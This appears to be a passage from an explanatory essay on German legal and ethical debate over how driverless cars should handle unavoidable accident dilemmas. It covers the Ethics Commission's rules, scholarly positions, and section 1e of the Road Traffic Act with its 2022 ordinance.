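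The ethics of risk, a branch of moral philosophy, concerns who may impose a danger on whom and how much harm results. In *Unfallalgorithmen* ("Accident Algorithms"), Schäffner uses its concepts to criticise existing proposals and develop an alternative that considers context. The mother's case suggests why context matters, since two people can face very different risks under the same program. This problem doesn't arise with Hilgendorf's three children, because all of them would be hit if the car went straight on. Steering left makes none of them worse off, so each has a reason to accept the rule whatever their habits.

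The argument is even weaker in the occupant case. One person dies under either program, so a rule that favours occupants only moves the risk from people in cars to people on foot. Someone who never travels by car would face more risk without any benefit.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Weigend would let a random generator decide, because he sees two equal duties not to kill. Wörner objects that only saving the teenagers requires a positive command, but she acknowledges a way around this objection, which Weigend takes from the legal philosopher Ulfrid Neumann. If the duties are judged by their aims, sparing the teenagers and sparing the mother and child are two rescues of equal rank, and the programmer acts lawfully whichever he chooses. Wörner replies that the switchman could then also lawfully divert a wagon carrying five people onto five workers who were safe. Anyone who accepts that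 has changed the foundations of the law of necessity and should defend the change openly.

Hilgendorf objects that the generator might select the option that kills all three children when two could have lived, and he asks who would explain that to the parents. A programmer could avoid this by leaving the worst option out of the draw. Hilgendorf also objects that whoever leaves the decision to chance has still made a decision and is responsible for it, which is harder to avoid.

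In the teenagers case, a random choice with equal odds would kill three and a half people on average, compared with five if the car always stayed in its lane and two if it always swerved. In the occupant case, it would give the occupant and the pedestrian the same chance. But if either choice is lawful, as Wörner understands the argument, a manufacturer does not have to use the random generator. It could program every car to save the customer, and since the killing would then be lawful, the pedestrian would have no right of self-defence against it.

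## The Ethics Commission's rules and the 2021 Act on personal features and numbers

While criminal lawyers argued about what existing law allows, the federal transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving to draw up ethical guidelines. It first met on 30 September 2016 and published 20 rules the following June (Ethics Commission 2017). Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The other 13 members included philosophers, lawyers and engineers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the president of the ADAC motoring club, a consumer advocate, and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Hilgendorf led the working group on unavoidable harm. Nida-Rümelin was not a member but spoke to the Commission about dilemma situations in January 2017.

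The rules are recommendations, and most concern other matters, such as licensing, liability and data. Rule 5 asks manufacturers to prevent dilemmas from arising, for instance by improving sensors and brakes or by keeping the cars to roads where little can go wrong. Under rule 7, a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The Commission knew that such damage could cause wider harm, such as an oil spill from a rammed tanker or a blackout across a city. It kept the rule because engineers can implement it and it should achieve the greatest reduction in harm in most cases.

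In Rule 8, the Commission holds that a choice between one life and another depends too much on the particular situation for anyone to program it in an ethically unquestionable way. A court can decide afterwards, when it knows the circumstances, whether to excuse a human driver who killed one person to save others, but a programmer can't turn that judgment into a general instruction. The explanatory text gives the example of a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver can choose to drive off the cliff to spare them. In an automated car, the programmer makes that choice for the person inside, and the Commission finds this troubling even if the programmer chooses correctly.

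### Rule 9 and the reasons for it

Since the car will do something in such an accident, rule 9 sets limits. It strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features and also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. However, general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "may be justifiable". Those involved in creating mobility risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

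The German original is worded more cautiously about numbers than the translation. The Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren (2017) calls such programming *vertretbar*, a word German lawyers use for a position one can reasonably defend even though others reject it. They would call a lawful killing *gerechtfertigt*, so the clause doesn't declare any killing lawful. It covers deaths as well as injuries, because the explanatory text refers to the lowest possible number of people injured or killed.

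A program that steers at one person because this spares three closely resembles offsetting victims, and the Commission tries to explain how it differs. It accepts that lawmakers should respect the Constitutional Court's ruling on hijacked planes, while noting that the ruling is controversial. But it considers programming a different case, because the programmer works with probabilities and the victims are still unknown. In its view, a program that minimises the number of victims could be compatible with human dignity if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". This is essentially Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument, including the comparison with vaccination, with a strict condition added.

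In the next paragraph, the Commission refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It classifies every killing by an automated car as a wrong and holds that nobody is obliged to sacrifice their own life for others. It allows for a possible exception when several people are already in imminent danger, because it then seems reasonable to demand the course of action that kills the fewest people. The members could not reach a consensus on this and recommended further study.

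The most coherent reading is that the ban on offsetting applies when a car would endanger someone who was safe, and that numbers may count when everyone at risk was already in danger. On this reading, the car in the teenagers case stays in its lane, and in Hilgendorf's narrow street it steers towards the one child instead of hitting all three. But the comparison with vaccination doesn't support this reading. The comparison depends on nobody knowing the victims when the program is written, which is equally true of the teenagers and of the mother and child. There, only the condition of equal benefit rules out the swerve, since a careful pedestrian would be worse off.

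Taken literally, that condition would rule out almost any program. Better brakes, for example, help someone who walks along a main road every day more than someone who seldom goes out. The members may have meant only that nobody's risk should rise. They did not settle the point or choose between the two lines of reasoning.

The Commission's explanation of the last clause also leaves unclear who counts as "uninvolved". The Commission denies that a car must always rank its occupants below innocent people outside, because this could oblige the occupants to give up their lives. But it also says the occupants may not save themselves at the expense of uninvolved people. If the term means people whom only the evasive manoeuvre would endanger, the children on the hillside road are not among them, and the car may brake and stay on the road. If it means anyone who isn't using a vehicle, the children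 are uninvolved, and the car might have to go over the cliff.

On the manufacturer's liability, the Commission follows Hilgendorf closely, down to the comparison with airbags.

### The scholars' premises and the four clauses

Engländer's article predates the Commission's report, so his view of rule 9 can only be inferred from his premises. The report's passage on offsetting doesn't discuss him, and the literature it lists includes Hilgendorf, Joerden, and Sander and Hollering, but not Engländer.

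The ban on personal features follows from Engländer's rule against weighing lives. To justify sparing a child by killing a pensioner, a manufacturer would have to argue that the child's life substantially outweighs the pensioner's, and Engländer accepts no such ranking. The ban is also useful where his rule gives less guidance. If a child and a pensioner are both already in a car's path and it must hit one of them, weighing their lives cannot justify either choice, but the Commission's clause at least prevents the manufacturer from deciding by age.

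His exception for a person who caused the danger is compatible with this clause because it depends on what the person did, not on features he has regardless of his conduct, such as age, gender or constitution. The man who pushes a skip into the road loses some protection whatever his age, and he has full protection again when he is standing at a bus stop an hour later. The Commission itself distinguishes between people according to their part in creating a risk when it gives uninvolved persons special protection.

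The distinction can be hard to draw in practice. If Weigend's man in the road has had a heart attack, he is hardly responsible for the danger, but a heart condition is also part of his physical constitution. A program that assessed degrees of responsibility would soon need the kind of information that rule 9 forbids it to use against him, and much more of it than a program that only identified who created the danger.

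The protection of uninvolved persons fits Engländer's conclusion that a car may not save its user by killing someone else, but his conclusion protects every other road user, involved or not. If a car can save its occupant only by forcing an oncoming motorcyclist off the road, Engländer forbids the manoeuvre. The motorcyclist takes part in traffic and arguably helps to create its risks, so the Commission's last clause may not protect him. He would then have to rely on the general ban on offsetting victims.

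Engländer and the Commission appear to disagree about numbers. In Hilgendorf's street example, three lives do not outweigh one on Engländer's premises, so sparing two children can't justify hitting only the child on the left. Since he accepts permitted risk for a car that stays on course, his position seems to lead to three deaths. The Commission thinks it reasonable to demand that two of the children survive.

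Engländer and the Commission may be closer than this suggests. The Commission also regards the death of the one child as a wrong, and Engländer distinguishes outsiders from people already in danger, at least when he considers excuses. Antje von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus* ("Death by Algorithm"), cites him and Hilgendorf for the view that a human driver who saves others by steering at an uninvolved person has, in principle, no excuse. Engländer could argue that steering left in the narrow street does not divert the danger onto anyone, because the car would have hit that child anyway. Permitted risk might then cover the manoeuvre without any weighing of lives.

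Hilgendorf helped draft rule 9, and his views match it almost clause by clause. But he argues that the car *must* take the course with the fewest deaths among people equally at risk. The Commission says only that such programming may be defensible, so evidently not all his colleagues agreed with him.

Hörnle and Wohlers are further from the Commission on the ban on offsetting. Von Ungern-Sternberg reports that they would grant the supra-legal excuse to a human driver who avoids a child in the road by steering at an adult on the pavement, and that they defend the switchman's excuse because he prevents the greater harm. Both points concern a person in an emergency, and neither makes a program lawful. Their interest in consequences could also weaken the case for the ban on personal features, because counting years of life instead of lives requires knowing the victims' ages. However, their case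 for the excuse does not commit them to counting years of life.

### Which criteria human dignity allows

Von Ungern-Sternberg, a professor of public law in Trier, approaches the question through constitutional law. She thinks human dignity does not in itself forbid leaving a decision about life and death to an algorithm, as some lawyers argue it does for autonomous weapons. German law already sets rules in advance for who receives a donor organ and when the police may shoot a hostage-taker. Such rules respect dignity if they use acceptable criteria, such as equal chances, responsibility or need.

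Personal features are not an acceptable basis for choosing who dies. Von Ungern-Sternberg compares the right to life with the right to vote. An 18-year-old will live with the results of an election far longer than an 88-year-old, but each has one vote. Courts likewise don't punish the killing of a young person more severely than the killing of an old one. Most participants in the Moral Machine, a worldwide online survey by MIT, favoured saving children at the expense of the elderly, but on her analysis a manufacturer may not follow that preference.

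Von Ungern-Sternberg does allow a program to use personal features when it forecasts injuries. According to figures she quotes for drivers in collisions, a woman is 28 per cent more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A program that ignored these differences would underestimate the danger to women and older people, but taking them into account would often mean steering towards men and the young, because they are more likely to survive. She considers this justified because the aim is to prevent deaths, not to rank people.

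This is hard to reconcile with the wording of rule 9, which prohibits *any* distinction based on age or gender. To the 20-year-old whom the car hits, it makes little difference whether the program valued his life less or merely rated his chances higher. She sees that the approach needs limits and asks whether a difference in risk of 10, 25 or 50 per cent should be enough to decide the matter. She suggests a margin within which the program treats two people's risks as equal.

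Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks favouring the occupants also violates the equal right to life. Criminal law may excuse a driver who saves herself, but the occupant of an automated car is more like a train passenger, who has no influence over how an accident unfolds. She expects manufacturers to favour occupants unless the law stops them. In studies she cites, people approve of cars that protect everyone equally but would rather buy one that favours them.

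Her answer on numbers is the most permissive. If a car can hit either four pedestrians crossing the road or one on the pavement, she thinks it may be programmed to hit the one. The law would then be distributing the risks of traffic to protect as many lives as possible, which is different from ordering a plane to be shot down. Doctors do something similar after a disaster, when they use scarce resources to save as many patients as they can. She adds that the program doesn't disadvantage any particular group, because chance determines whether someone is in the larger or the smaller party.

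Here she goes beyond the Commission, which refuses to let a car sacrifice one person for several, and contradicts Engländer's premises. Her point about chance is also weaker than it looks, because people who usually walk alone or keep to the pavement would be in the smaller party more often than others. A doctor who treats the patients with the best prospects, moreover, doesn't injure anyone who was healthy.

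But von Ungern-Sternberg regards counting victims as permissible, not required. Parliament could equally have cars choose at random, or put the risk on whoever breaks a traffic rule, such as a pedestrian crossing on red. It could also forbid automated cars to leave the carriageway in a dilemma, so that people on the pavement would be as safe from them as from a train on its rails. That last option would produce much the same result as Engländer's view in the teenagers case, but as a political choice rather than a consequence of the ban on weighing lives.

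### What became law

In July 2021 parliament added rules on driverless vehicles to the Road Traffic Act. Section 1e(2) requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must consider how important each is and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must apply "no further weighting on the basis of personal features".

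Parliament adopted rule 7 and the first clause of rule 9. It left out the ban on offsetting victims, the clause on numbers and the protection of uninvolved people. The Act neither forbids nor requires a car to kill one person to save five.

A manufacturer might argue that parliament excluded only personal features and so left every other criterion open, and that a system designed to reduce harm should keep the number of deaths low. This argument works reasonably well in the case of the three children, but it is a weak justification for hitting the mother and child, because a rule on vehicle equipment doesn't obviously change section 34 of the Criminal Code. On Wörner's reading of the Constitutional Court, parliament could not have permitted that manoeuvre.

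Parliament's silence leaves the decision to companies that have a commercial interest in their customers and can't be sure how a criminal court would judge them. It can also be challenged under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to protect life. A program that saves more people could be one way to meet that duty. The Convention has no express guarantee of dignity like the one in the Basic Law, so other European countries may find it easier to adopt such a program.

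The Act has no separate rule on occupants. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, then the federal transport ministry, partly filled this gap with its *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). Under this regulation, if a car can save its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, it must not treat protecting those people as less important than protecting the occupants. Lawyers call this the Mercedes rule, after a Mercedes representative who had announced that the company's cars would put their occupants first.

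In the occupant case, a car that always swerves into the pedestrian would break this rule, while one that always spares the pedestrian would comply. A car that draws lots also seems to comply, because ranking the lives equally doesn't determine which one to save. Engländer and the Commission would both forbid drawing lots. However, the ordinance protects both other road users and uninvolved third parties, so it covers the oncoming motorcyclist, whom the Commission's last clause may leave out.

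In the ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires a car to avoid collisions by emergency braking, or by swerving where this endangers nobody else. In the teenagers case, this provision therefore doesn't require the car to swerve into the mother and child, though it doesn't expressly forbid it either. The Federal Motor Transport Authority checks that a vehicle meets these requirements before approving it, much as Hilgendorf had proposed.

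The government's recent bills do not change the dilemma rule. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), a bill from January, changes only the first paragraph of section 1e, so that an EU approval can take the place of a German one. The Deutscher Bundestag passed it, with some changes, on 26 March 2026. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026), an August bill to reduce bureaucracy in transport, proposes further amendments to the Road Traffic Act, but none of them concerns section 1e.

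Few cars on German roads are yet subject to the rule. In *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) reports that driverless vehicles may operate only in approved areas and that many cities are testing them in public transport. Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop even their less advanced systems, which still need a driver ready to take over, because of high costs and low demand. According to the studies and companies that the service surveyed, the main obstacle to wider use is the lack of internationally uniform rules. The service doesn't mention dilemma situations in its summary of the legal problems.
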